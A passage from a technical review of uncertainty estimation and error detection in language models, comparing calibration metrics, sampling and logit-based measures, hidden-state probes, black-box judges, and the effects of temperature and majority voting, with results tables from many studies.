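ECE = Σ (n_b/n) × |accuracy in bin b − average confidence in bin b|

The Brier score is the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences.

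Suppose a model gives 60 answers with confidence 0.9, of which 45 are right, and 40 answers with confidence 0.6, of which 24 are right. The first row of the table shows how these confidences score, and the other rows show how replacement values score.

| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.6, as above | 0.09 | 0.222 | 0.58 |
| 0.69 for every answer | 0 | 0.214 | 0.50 |
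| 0.09 or 0.06 | 0.61 | 0.587 | 0.58 |

In the second row, every answer gets the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. Calibration is perfect and the Brier score improves, but the confidence no longer helps decide which answers to check. In the third row, the confidence values are badly miscalibrated but rank the answers as well as before. With enough marked answers, a researcher can usually correct this kind of miscalibration by fitting a curve from score to accuracy, but such rescaling doesn't improve a poor ranking.

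AUROC is also the fairer score for entropy and perplexity, which are not probabilities. To calculate ECE for them, researchers must first convert them to a scale from 0 to 1, so the result depends partly on the conversion.

### A benchmark of 21 methods

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, compared 21 measures on TriviaQA (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics) and HumanEval (164 programming problems). They used two small Qwen3 models, two small Llama 3.2 models and DeepSeek-V3. They accessed DeepSeek-V3 through an interface and could test it only with measures that need no probabilities. The table gives AUROC on TriviaQA when the models answered without writing their reasoning. Deg is based on the average similarity between sampled answers.

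| Measure | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | 0.676 | 0.847 | 0.618 | 0.597 |
| Perplexity | 0.710 | 0.821 | 0.628 | 0.606 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.694 | 0.825 | 0.581 | 0.590 |
| P(True) | 0.650 | 0.858 | 0.523 | 0.487 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.769 | 0.814 |
| Deg | 0.699 | 0.757 | 0.814 | 0.836 |

For the Llama models, comparing sampled answers worked much better than any measure based on one answer. The opposite was true for Qwen3 4B, where a single answer's probability was more informative than semantic entropy. P(True) was the best measure for ranking answers on Qwen3 4B but was useless on Llama 3.2 3B. Even on Qwen3 4B, its probabilities were among the worst, with a calibration error of 0.53, compared with 0.22 for sequence probability.

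The task mattered too. The next table gives AUROC for semantic entropy, with Deg in brackets, when the models wrote out their reasoning first.

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.81 (0.84) | 0.74 (0.88) | 0.50 (0.60) |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.78 (0.81) | 0.61 (0.67) | 0.41 (0.54) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.83 (0.86) | 0.69 (0.82) | 0.41 (0.60) |

Semantic entropy was no better than guessing on programming problems. One likely reason is that the model that groups the answers was trained on pairs of ordinary sentences, which doesn't prepare it to recognize when two differently written programs do the same thing. Running the programs on the same inputs would be a more natural way to group them. Deg beat semantic entropy in all nine comparisons and tied for first overall with EigV, a related measure.

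Ou and colleagues' suggestion that right and wrong answers may be easier to tell apart on DeepSeek-V3 than on the small models needs correcting. It is based on DeepSeek-V3's higher average scores on TriviaQA and GSM8K, but those averages include the area under the precision–recall curve, which rises with the share of right answers even if the measure of uncertainty is worthless. On TriviaQA, Deg's area under that curve was 0.79 on DeepSeek-V3 and 0.54 on Qwen3 4B, but its AUROC was only 0.57 on DeepSeek-V3, compared with 0.76 on Qwen3 4B.

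They also conclude that larger models are better calibrated, on the grounds that the measures assign them less uncertainty. But uncertainty would also fall if a model became more confident in its errors. Calibration error is more direct evidence. For semantic entropy without reasoning, it was lower for the larger model in four of the six comparisons and higher in the other two.

### Answer length and grading

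In some tests, the length of an answer predicts hallucination as well as measures of uncertainty do. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues tested 46 such measures on three older models, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 2, in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). One of their tasks, RAGTruth, consists of answers based on supplied documents, in which people have marked every unsupported statement. Among the answers from Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth contained an unsupported statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. The number of tokens alone had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 measures. Within groups of answers of similar length, the token count's AUROC fell to between 0.54 and 0.57.

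A measure that tends to change with answer length, such as sequence probability, can appear to detect errors when it mainly detects long answers. Comparing answers of similar length reveals this problem. On Mistral, sequence probability remained informative in all five length groups, with an AUROC of at least 0.64. On both Llama models, its AUROC was near or below chance.

Grading can produce the same illusion. If a program accepts only answers that exactly match "Paris", it marks "Paris, the capital of France" as wrong. That answer also has a lower sequence probability because it is longer, so the measure seems to detect an error when the answer is right. Many studies avoid this problem by using a language model as the grader, but that can introduce other errors. Agnimo and colleagues graded three of their tasks with Llama 3.1 70B, then again with a Qwen model. The grades agreed closely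 on short answers. On long answers, Qwen found fewer errors, but the comparison between measures stayed the same. This is reassuring, though the two models may make the same mistakes.

More broadly, they found that the best measure depends more on the task than on the model. They compared rankings of the measures using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ was only 0.09 to 0.13 when the model stayed the same and the task changed, but 0.30 to 0.71 when the task stayed the same and the model changed. Most measures were useful for short factual questions, but few were useful for checking an answer against supplied documents. A measure should therefore be tested on graded examples of the intended task. Sequence probability is a sensible starting point because it takes almost no extra computation and ranks answers in much the same order as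 two elaborate measures that did well.

### Logit magnitude

Because softmax uses only the differences between logits, every measure based on next-token probabilities treats logits of 2, 1 and 0 like logits of 12, 11 and 10. Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, propose a measure that doesn't. For each token, logit magnitude takes the K largest logits, ignores any negative ones, and calculates

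u = √(Σ ℓ_k²)

This gives 2.2 for the first set of logits and 19.1 for the second, where a higher value counts as more uncertain. An answer's score is the average of its highest few token scores, typically five or ten, so a long run of easy tokens doesn't obscure an uncertain one. The program can also stop generating text once no new token has entered this highest-scoring group for a while.

They compared it with semantic entropy on questions about news articles (NewsQA) and medical records (emrQA). The table gives AUROC, with early stopping for logit magnitude.

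| Model and test | Semantic entropy | Logit magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B, NewsQA | 0.761 | 0.750 |
| Qwen3.5 4B, emrQA | 0.667 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 4 4B, emrQA | 0.671 | 0.740 |

Logit magnitude did clearly better than semantic entropy on the medical records in emrQA. It also needed far fewer generated tokens per question, 38 with Qwen and 18 with Gemma, compared with 430 and 216 for semantic entropy. Most of the saving comes from generating one answer instead of about ten. Stopping early saves less because the answers are short. On CoQA, a set of conversational questions, it reduced the average from 19.4 tokens to 16.3 and the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.791.

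It is less clear why the measure works. The ordinary training loss depends only on a model's probabilities, so the absolute size of the logits may mean different things in different models. Zhu and colleagues report that logit magnitude failed for Llama 3 on emrQA. They attribute the failure to poorly calibrated logits but have not worked out when this happens.

They also trained a small network to predict the logit-magnitude score from the question alone. Its predictions, made before the model had written anything, reached an AUROC of 0.717 for Qwen3.5 4B on NewsQA. Much of what such measures detect may therefore be the difficulty of the question rather than an error in a particular answer.

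### What post-training changes

Pretraining rewards calibrated probabilities. If a text continues with "A" 70% of the time and "B" otherwise, and the model gives "A" a probability of q, its average loss is

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.7. Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for each right answer has a different optimum. If "A" is right in 70% of such cases, the average reward is

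0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

which is highest at q = 1. The model does best by always answering "A", and its probability then says nothing about the 30% of cases in which "A" is wrong. Real training may stop well short of this point, so the calculation gives the direction of the pressure and not the size of the effect.

Sampling-based measures also become less reliable, because they depend on variation among the answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) warns that instruction-tuned models may give answers with nearly the same meaning even when they are uncertain, which makes semantic entropy too low. Drawing more samples or using a more random decoding rule can produce other answers, but with extra computation and less stable results. The paper instead proposes further training to make the samples more diverse.

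Post-training may not always do harm. Zhu and colleagues attribute the better-behaved logits of recent models to it, but they did not compare models before and after post-training. Researchers could test this on Olmo 3 by asking the base model and the model from each later training stage the same questions, then measuring accuracy, calibration error and AUROC for each.

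## Do hidden states predict errors better than the text does?

A model can give a confident error the same probabilities as a right answer, but its hidden states (its internal activations) may still differ between the two. Much of what a probe finds in the hidden states may also be visible in the question and answer, so a fair test has to compare the probe with a good predictor that sees only that text.

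### Five scores from inside the model

A correctness probe is the most direct method. A researcher asks the model many questions with known answers, marks each answer right or wrong, and saves the activation at the token where the model gives its answer. The probe then learns to predict the mark from the activation. For example, *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, 2026) used the activation at the answer letter of multiple-choice questions, about 70% of the way through the network.

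Kossen, Han and colleagues introduced semantic entropy probes in 2024 to avoid the computation that repeated sampling requires. Training a probe involves sampling several answers to each question, calculating their semantic entropy, and fitting the probe to predict it from the activations of a single run. The trained probe needs only one run per question. Simple linear probes can predict both semantic entropy and correctness, according to *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)* (2026). Training a semantic entropy probe doesn't require answers marked as right or wrong, but like semantic entropy itself, the probe misses errors that the model repeats in every sample.

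Distance scores measure how unusual an activation is. The researcher runs the model on a set of reference texts, calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the activations, and scores each new activation h by its squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ)

The distance d gives more weight to deviations in directions where activations vary little. An activation 2 units from the mean has d² = 1 along an axis with a variance of 4, but d² = 4 along an axis with a variance of 1. Agnimo and colleagues benchmarked 46 measures, and two versions of this distance were among the five worst in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and task. They suggest that a made-up answer is still typical output for the model, so its activations need not be unusual.

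Attention scores use the weights that attention heads give to earlier tokens. One example is the lookback ratio

r = A_prompt / (A_prompt + A_answer)

where A_prompt is a head's average attention to the tokens of the prompt and A_answer is its average attention to the tokens written so far. A classifier takes the ratios from all the heads as its input. A low ratio can be a sign that the model is extending its own text instead of using a document in the prompt.

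Attention scores can also reflect the length of an answer. AttentionScore, a different measure that adds up contributions from all the tokens, was the best of the 46 for Llama 2 13B's answers based on documents. But its AUROC was 0.69, lower than that of a token count. When answers were grouped by length, AttentionScore's AUROC ranged from 0.50 for the shortest group to 0.77 for the longest.

Dispersion scores measure how much a token's activation changes from layer to layer. Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Uncertainty from Sequential Internal Dispersion in Large Language Models*, calculate three numbers for every token of an answer. One is the entropy of the next-token probabilities. Another is the logarithm of the determinant of the activations' covariance matrix, which measures their overall spread. The last is the circular variance, which measures differences in direction:

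c = 1 − ‖(1/(L + 1)) Σ ĥ(ℓ)‖

Here ĥ(ℓ) is the residual stream after layer ℓ, scaled to length 1, and the sum covers the embedding and all L layers. If all the vectors point the same way, their average has length 1, so c is 0. Two vectors at right angles have an average of length 0.71, so c is 0.29.

A small transformer then processes the numbers for the whole answer in order, so a brief change is not averaged away. In the answer "Praia is a city in Portugal, not a country", the spread rose sharply at "Portugal", which is wrong because Praia is the capital of Cape Verde. The full method, SIVR, also uses a compressed version of the hidden states.

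### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

Srey and colleagues compared several kinds of score on the same 12 datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B.

| Score | Learns from marked answers? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability | no | 0.653 |
| Token entropy | no | 0.670 |
| Semantic entropy | no | 0.692 |
| Lookback ratios | yes | 0.721 |
| Mahalanobis distances plus sequence probability | yes | 0.746 |
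| Correctness probe on the last token | yes | 0.767 |
| SIVR | yes | 0.809 |

The methods that use internals did best, but only they were trained on marked answers to the same kinds of question. The table therefore doesn't show how much of their advantage comes from hidden states and how much from training. Distance also looks more useful here than in the benchmark of 46 measures, probably because a classifier learned to combine the distances from different layers.

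The benefit of training shrinks or disappears on unfamiliar questions. Srey and colleagues trained classifiers for Ministral 8B on one of seven question sets and tested them on the others. The next table shows the average AUROC. The in-domain figures are calculated from the reported declines.

| Input to the classifier | Same question set | Different question set |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states | 0.712 | 0.494 |
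| Dispersion and token entropy | 0.727 | 0.606 |
| Both (SIVR) | 0.733 | 0.587 |

On a new set of questions, the classifier that used hidden states was no better than guessing. On TriviaQA its score fell from 0.85 to 0.41, which means it usually ranked wrong answers above right ones. The score of the classifier that used only three numbers per token fell from 0.84 to 0.73. Adding hidden states to those numbers slightly improved results on familiar questions but worsened them on unfamiliar ones.

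Srey and colleagues attribute the collapse to the many dimensions of hidden states, which make it easy to learn details specific to one task. That may not fully explain it. The collapse evidently occurred even with the version they had compressed to its ten main components to reduce overfitting, since the in-domain average of 0.712 matches that version. The result fits the earlier finding that truth probes for different tasks rely on almost entirely different entries of the activation.

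### Can a model encode the right answer and give a wrong one?

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled several answers to each question from Mistral 7B and kept the one that a probe rated most likely to be correct. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly.

| Way of choosing | TriviaQA | Mathematics | WinoBias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 63% | 55% | 77% |
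| Random sample | 64% | 52% | 77% |
| Most common answer | 67% | 57% | 77% |
| Probe | 71% | 70% | 79% |

The probe's 15-point gain over greedy decoding in mathematics is evidence that the activations contain information about correctness that the usual output does not show. However, the probe could only choose a right answer if the model had generated one among its samples. Some of the gain may also come from easy choices. On TriviaQA questions that the model usually refused to answer, the probe raised accuracy from 6% to 28%, possibly in part by recognizing refusals. When most samples for a TriviaQA question were right, choosing the most common answer was more accurate than using the probe (99% against 89%).

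*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) summarizes several later studies that challenged the idea that probes detect correctness itself. Seo and colleagues traced much of the probes' accuracy to superficial patterns in the questions. Chi and colleagues found that when a model recalls a false fact, its hidden states look like those it has when it answers correctly. If so, a probe can detect when the model fails to recall anything, but not when it recalls something false.

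Ashuach and colleagues then tested whether a model's hidden states contain information about its own correctness that other models' hidden states lack. They gave the same questions to Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, and saved the activations at the last token of each question, before any answer. For each model, they trained probes to predict whether that model would answer correctly, one using its own activations and others using the activations of the other two models.

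On the full test sets, a model's own activations gave little or no advantage. One reason is that the models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematical ones, so a probe that predicts Llama's errors will also predict most of Qwen's. To remove this overlap, the researchers tested the same probes only on questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. The model's own activations then gave better predictions in all nine factual comparisons, but still not in mathematics.

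The advantage on factual questions is small. In a repeat of the experiment that added a larger Qwen model, it averaged 0.015 to 0.034 AUROC across layers for the three original models. The reported figures imply that the models' own probes scored only about 0.50 to 0.57 on these questions, so the private information exists but would be of little practical use there. The advantage appeared about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the network and grew in later layers, which fits the idea that it comes from factual recall. Probes kept much of their accuracy on factual questions when the researchers reduced the questions to names and nouns, so they may largely be detecting how familiar the subject is.

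### Estimates from text alone

Black-box methods can also be applied to closed models. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 of them on four models and four dataset settings. They sort the methods into five groups:

- Verbalized confidence asks the model for a number, or for several candidate answers with a probability for each.
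- Sampling compares repeated answers, sometimes to reworded questions.
- Explanation methods examine the reasoning that the model writes.
- Multi-agent methods have several copies or models discuss the answer.
- Hybrid methods combine such signals.

No method was best everywhere, but hybrid methods did well in most conditions. For open-ended questions, having the model compare several possible answers generally worked better than having it rate only one. Verbalized confidence takes little compute, but Wang and Zhang warn that it may reflect a learned style of speaking. Agreement between sampled texts can also perform comparably to measures that need more access to the model. Deg and EigV, the two best measures overall in the benchmark by Ou and colleagues, use only the sampled text.

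A separate model can also learn to judge the answers. In *Pinocchio*, Hayes, Pal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an open model with 8 billion parameters on 32,419 marked answers from seven models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. Given a question and an answer, Pinocchio estimates the probability that the answer is correct. It reached an AUROC of 0.862 on new answers from the same seven models. A version with 0.8 billion parameters did about as well on text.

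That score also draws on information outside the text of the answers. Eleven of the 20 benchmarks include images, and the prompt names the benchmark and the model that answered. Accuracy ranged from 17% on the hardest benchmark to 88% on the easiest, so a program could rank many answers correctly just by recognizing the benchmark. More demanding comparisons on the main test data give lower scores.

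| Answers that Pinocchio has to rank | AUROC |
|---|---|
| All benchmarks together, with names in the prompt | 0.863 |
| All benchmarks together, without names | 0.813 |
| Within one benchmark, averaged over 20 | 0.793 |
| Within one question that some models got right and others wrong | 0.726 |

A method that ignored the answer would score 0.5 in the last row, so Pinocchio must be using the answer as well as the difficulty of the question. Adding or removing phrases such as "I think" changed its AUROC by less than 0.02, so it isn't merely detecting hesitant language.

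Pinocchio can be used on a new model straight away, whereas a probe is fitted to the activations of one model. It averaged 0.814 on 13 models that were not in its training data, and scored 0.804 on one of them, GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released later. Its probabilities transferred less well than its rankings. On four open models its calibration error was 0.26, and correcting it with 100 marked answers reduced the error to about 0.06.

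Hayes and colleagues also compared Pinocchio with measures that require access to the model's probabilities. On 700 hard questions answered by Llama 3.1 8B, average log-probability had an AUROC of 0.413 and semantic entropy 0.476, compared with 0.811 for Pinocchio. But Pinocchio was trained on marked answers to these benchmarks, while the other measures had no training. The comparison also leaves out a probe on Llama's hidden states, so it doesn't show whether text or hidden states predict errors better. The study's only hidden-state probe, with an AUROC of 0.878, uses Pinocchio's own activations.

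### Both kinds of evidence on the same answers

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compares hidden states and text on the same data, using 16 methods, 17 datasets and four open models. Access to internals raised the best achievable score but did not reliably improve results. How well a method worked depended on both the task and the model.

Li, Ma and Wang measured how much hidden states add to a detector that already uses other information. They trained five classifiers, one each on the chosen answer, its length and format, its text, the question, and a set of signals that included token probabilities and agreement between samples. Another classifier combined their scores. They then added a hidden-state probe's score as a sixth input and repeated the test on the same answers.

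Both of their tasks concern cybersecurity. In one, the model recalls the catalogue numbers of attack techniques and software weaknesses, and an answer counts as wrong if it includes a number that does not exist. The other uses multiple-choice questions.

| Model and task | Everything except hidden states | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B, catalogue numbers | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
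| Llama 3.1 8B, catalogue numbers | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |

The probes' results looked best on catalogue numbers, but the probes added almost nothing there. For Qwen, the catalogue number alone predicted errors with a score of 0.983, which left little room for improvement. On multiple-choice questions, hidden states alone predicted errors slightly better than all the other information combined, and using both improved the predictions further.

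The gain from hidden states was largest for Llama, partly because the detector had received only the option Llama chose and not the explanation it usually wrote. Adding the full response reduced the gain from 0.060 to 0.039 (95% interval 0.026 to 0.052). Leaving out the token probabilities and repeated samples made hidden states appear to add more, but the final detector was worse. A large gain from hidden states can therefore mean only that the detector was weak without them.

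Even the full detector analyzed the text only by counting words and short strings of letters, so a language model might have found more. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested this on models that run the same layers several times. Across different questions, a fine-tuned language model that read the visible text predicted errors about as well as the hidden states did. Hidden states still helped to distinguish two answers to the same question.

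A correctness probe is still attractive for someone who runs an open model on one familiar task. It adds almost no computation per answer because the model computes the activations anyway, whereas sampling ten answers takes about ten times as much generation. The probe needs examples from that task marked correct or incorrect, and the user should also use them to check whether a simple classifier on the text does as well.

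### Known entities and confidence neurons

In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Balcells Obeso and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to look for features that change a model's behaviour, not only ones that predict its errors. They found some features that are active when a model recognizes a name, such as a film's or an athlete's, and others that are active when it doesn't. When they steered a chat model with the features for unknown names, it refused questions about people and works it knew. Steering with the features for known names made it invent details about unknown people and works instead of refusing.

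These features therefore affect whether the model attempts an answer, but they do not correct false information it has stored. A model may also recognize a name without having stored the fact the user asked for.

Other components affect how confident the model is in its next token. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes entropy neurons, which write to directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero. They barely change the logits directly, but they lengthen the residual-stream vector. The final normalization divides by that length, so all the logits shrink, as they do at a higher temperature. The token ranking stays the same, so this effect alone would change the model's confidence but not its greedy answer.

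Ashuach and colleagues propose a similar experiment on the correctness signal that probes detect, but their study does not include it. If the signal comes from recalling facts about the subject, changing the activations along the probe's direction should change how often the model answers correctly.

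## How do decoding and uncertainty affect each other?

Sampling at a different temperature can change a model's measured uncertainty without changing its weights. The measured uncertainty can also affect decoding, because a program can use it to choose between answers, abandon a weak attempt or give no answer.

### Temperature changes the score

Suppose a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2.

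| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 and 0.06 | 0.22 nats |
| 1 | 0.80 and 0.20 | 0.50 nats |
| 2 | 0.67 and 0.33 | 0.64 nats |

Temperature can change how entropy ranks questions by uncertainty when they have more than two possible answers. With only two, it changes the entropies but not their order. Suppose the model gives two answers to one question probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and on another question gives one answer 0.8 and ten others 0.02 each. At temperature 1 the entropies are 0.67 and 0.96, so the model looks less certain about the second question. At 0.5 they are 0.62 and 0.05, so it looks much more certain about the second. Temperature can therefore affect how well entropy detects errors.

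Herbold and Lemmerich (2026), in *A Formal Framework for Uncertainty Analysis of Text Generation*, argue that choosing a temperature effectively means choosing a different language model. A survey, *Internal Consistency and Self-Feedback in Large Language Models* (2024), had made a similar point. Temperature does change the probabilities, so an entropy value means little unless the temperature is known. But the model has the same weights at every temperature and, after the same text, ranks the possible next tokens in the same order. *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) tried seven temperatures from 0.5 to 5 to make models' outputs follow a target distribution. None worked as well as fine-tuning, because temperature can't move probability to outputs that the model ranks low.

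Software can also sample at one temperature and report probabilities at another without the user noticing. According to *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025), vLLM and OpenAI's API typically calculate log-probabilities at temperature 1, whatever the sampling temperature. In the example, a program that samples at 0.5 would give the first answer 94% of the time but report its probability as 80%.

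### Truncation hides alternatives

With top-p at 0.8, the sampler in the example would keep only the first answer. Every sample would then be that answer, so the estimated entropy would be zero however many samples the researcher drew.

Herbold and Lemmerich treat truncation rules as estimators that examine only part of the tree of possible texts. With top-k, it is hard to know how much probability that part contains. The k tokens kept at a step have at least 99% of the probability if one of them has 99%, but only k divided by the vocabulary size if all tokens are equally likely. Top-p guarantees a minimum share only at each token. If it keeps exactly 95% at each of 20 tokens, the remaining texts had only 0.95^20, or 36%, of the original probability. Many of the lost texts may mean the same as the remaining ones, so the effect on semantic entropy could be much smaller. Herbold and Lemmerich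 note that researchers have not systematically studied how the choice of estimator affects the result.

### Which temperature detects errors best?

Early work on semantic entropy used a temperature of 0.5, and the later *Nature* paper used 1. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) compared both temperatures with one tuned on separate questions with known answers. They sampled ten answers per question and grouped them by meaning. The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy for Qwen 2.5 7B.

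| Question set | T = 1 | T = 0.5 | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.755 | 0.833 | 0.849 |
| Natural Questions | 0.690 | 0.749 | 0.758 |
| SQuAD | 0.590 | 0.653 | 0.707 |

These tests measured how well entropy predicted whether the greedy answer was right. Temperature does not change the greedy answer, so the improvement comes entirely from better estimates of uncertainty. A method that learns a separate temperature for each token position did worse on all three sets than the single tuned temperature, and scored only 0.575 on SQuAD.

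Other studies differ on the best temperature. When *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) varied it from 0.25 to 2 on questions about images, most measures worked best near 1. *Generating with Confidence* (2023) explains that samples hardly vary at very low temperatures, which leaves little to measure.

Temperature has less effect on some results. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) compares reasoning chains whose entropy falls at every step with other chains. The former were 14 to 23 percentage points more accurate at four temperatures between 0.3 and 1. The gap showed no steady trend with temperature, and with 300 cases at each temperature, its variation could be due to chance. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) uses a model's expected accuracy over many answers to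 a question, rather than the correctness of one answer, as the target for confidence estimators. Both this target and the estimators' scores were broadly stable across three temperatures.

A temperature that improves calibration can also make the answers worse, so *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) recommends looking at accuracy as well as calibration. One way to avoid this conflict is to use a low temperature for the answer the user sees and a higher one for the samples used to measure uncertainty.

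### Majority voting

Samples can also help to choose the answer. In self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2022, a model writes several chains of reasoning and the program returns the most common final answer. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that voting over 512 attempts per question raised the accuracy of Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 from 68% to 82%, but the extra attempts used 100 million tokens.

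Voting helps only if the right answer is more common than any single wrong one, because an error that most samples share will win the vote. Suppose there are two possible answers and the samples are independent. A majority of three is right 64.8% of the time if each sample is right 60% of the time, but only 35.2% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. In the second case, adding more votes makes the majority less accurate.

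### Weighted votes and abandoned attempts

DeepConf, the method that Fu and colleagues propose, gives more weight to attempts that the model wrote with more confidence. For each token, it takes the k most probable candidates and calculates

C = −(1/k) Σ log p_j

A more peaked distribution gives a higher C, because the unlikely candidates have large negative logarithms. With k = 2, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 2.31. Averaging C over a whole attempt can hide a short passage where the reasoning broke down, so DeepConf averages it over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens. To save computation, it works as follows:

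1. The program completes 16 attempts at the question and records the lowest window average in each.
2. It sets a threshold that only the most confident 10% of these attempts pass. (A more cautious version lets 90% pass.)
3. It starts new attempts and abandons each one as soon as a window falls below the threshold.
4. Attempts that pass vote with a weight equal to their confidence. Sampling stops when one answer has 95% of the weight or the number of attempts reaches 512.

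The table compares the 10% version with ordinary voting over 512 attempts. HMMT and BRUMO are also mathematics competitions.

| Model and test | One attempt | Ordinary voting | DeepConf | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 86.4% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.8% | 77.6% | 64% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2025 | 71.7% | 80.1% | 80.2% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 78.0% | 93.3% | 92.4% | 56% |
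| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.1% | 97.9% | 85% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.8% | 92.0% | 76% |

DeepConf's savings in computation are more consistent than its gains in accuracy. Its best-known result, 99.9% on AIME 2025 with GPT-OSS-120B, comes from a version that completes all 512 attempts and keeps the 10% with the most confident endings, so it saves no computation. Ordinary voting scored 97.0%, a difference of less than one problem out of 30. The same version lowered accuracy on HMMT 2025 from 92.9% to 88.9%, which the researchers attribute to confident errors. DeepConf sets a new threshold for each question, so it doesn't need one from other data. But the threshold is relative, so the most confident 10% of attempts pass even if every attempt is wrong.

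Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, tested whether such scores can tell right from wrong attempts at the same problem. This is a harder test than the usual AUROC, which can be high simply because a score is higher on easy problems. It is also the relevant test for voting, where attempts at the same problem compete. They also propose prefix consistency as an alternative to confidence scores. The program cuts off each attempt after 75% of its tokens, has the model write the rest again, and checks whether the answer stays the same. The table gives the AUROC within problems for prefix consistency and for DeepConf's score based on the end of an attempt. FrontierScience-Olympiad is a set of difficult science problems.

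| Model and test | DeepConf's final-part score | Prefix consistency |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 0.703 | 0.669 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, FrontierScience | 0.565 | 0.719 |
| Ministral3-14B, AIME 2025 | 0.421 | 0.756 |
| Ministral3-14B, FrontierScience | 0.349 | 0.652 |

Ministral's confidence tended to be higher at the end of wrong attempts than at the end of right ones, so a score based on that confidence would give more weight to errors. Prefix consistency was the best of six scores in 15 of 20 combinations of model and test.

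It works because right answers survive the rewriting more often. For GPT-OSS-120B on FrontierScience, the rewritten attempt gave the same answer 66.0% of the time if the first answer was right and 22.3% if it was wrong. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and a single attempt is right with probability π. When the rewritten attempt changes the answer, each answer gets the same partial vote and the two cancel out. When it doesn't, the answer gets a full vote. With enough attempts, the right answer therefore wins if

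π × 0.660 > (1 − π) × 0.223

which holds when π is above about 25%, compared with 50% for ordinary voting. This figure is too optimistic for the hardest problems, because Iwase and colleagues found that right answers survive less often when the model rarely finds them. Errors can also be stubborn. On AIME 2025, 61.7% of GPT-OSS-120B's wrong answers came back after rewriting, perhaps partly because the retained text already contained the mistake.

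Rewriting the last quarter of each attempt takes 25% more tokens, which could instead be used for more ordinary votes, so Iwase and colleagues compared the methods at equal numbers of generated tokens. Prefix consistency needed a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens than ordinary voting to reach 99% of the improvement that ordinary voting can bring over a single attempt. But it needed more tokens than ordinary voting for Nemotron3-30B on AIME 2025, where single attempts were already right 90.2% of the time and voting reached 96.7%. In that case, ordinary voting that stopped once the result was clear used fewer tokens.

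### Temperature set by context

A program can also adjust the temperature before or during generation, instead of choosing between finished answers. Entropy-based dynamic temperature (EDT) adjusts it at every token according to the entropy. *Read the Room Before Your Model Generates* (Kong and Lin, 2026) uses the model's hidden states to judge what kind of conversation it is in. A small network converts the prompt's activations at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B into a vector of 32 numbers. Kong and Lin trained it on about 34,000 prompts that GPT-4o had sorted into nine types, such as "rigorous" and "playful".

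The program compares the vector with five axes whose ends have temperatures chosen by hand. One axis runs from "rigorous" at 0.30 to "brainstorming" at 1.40. If the prompt's vector has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with the rigorous direction, this axis suggests

0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 × 1.40 = 0.41

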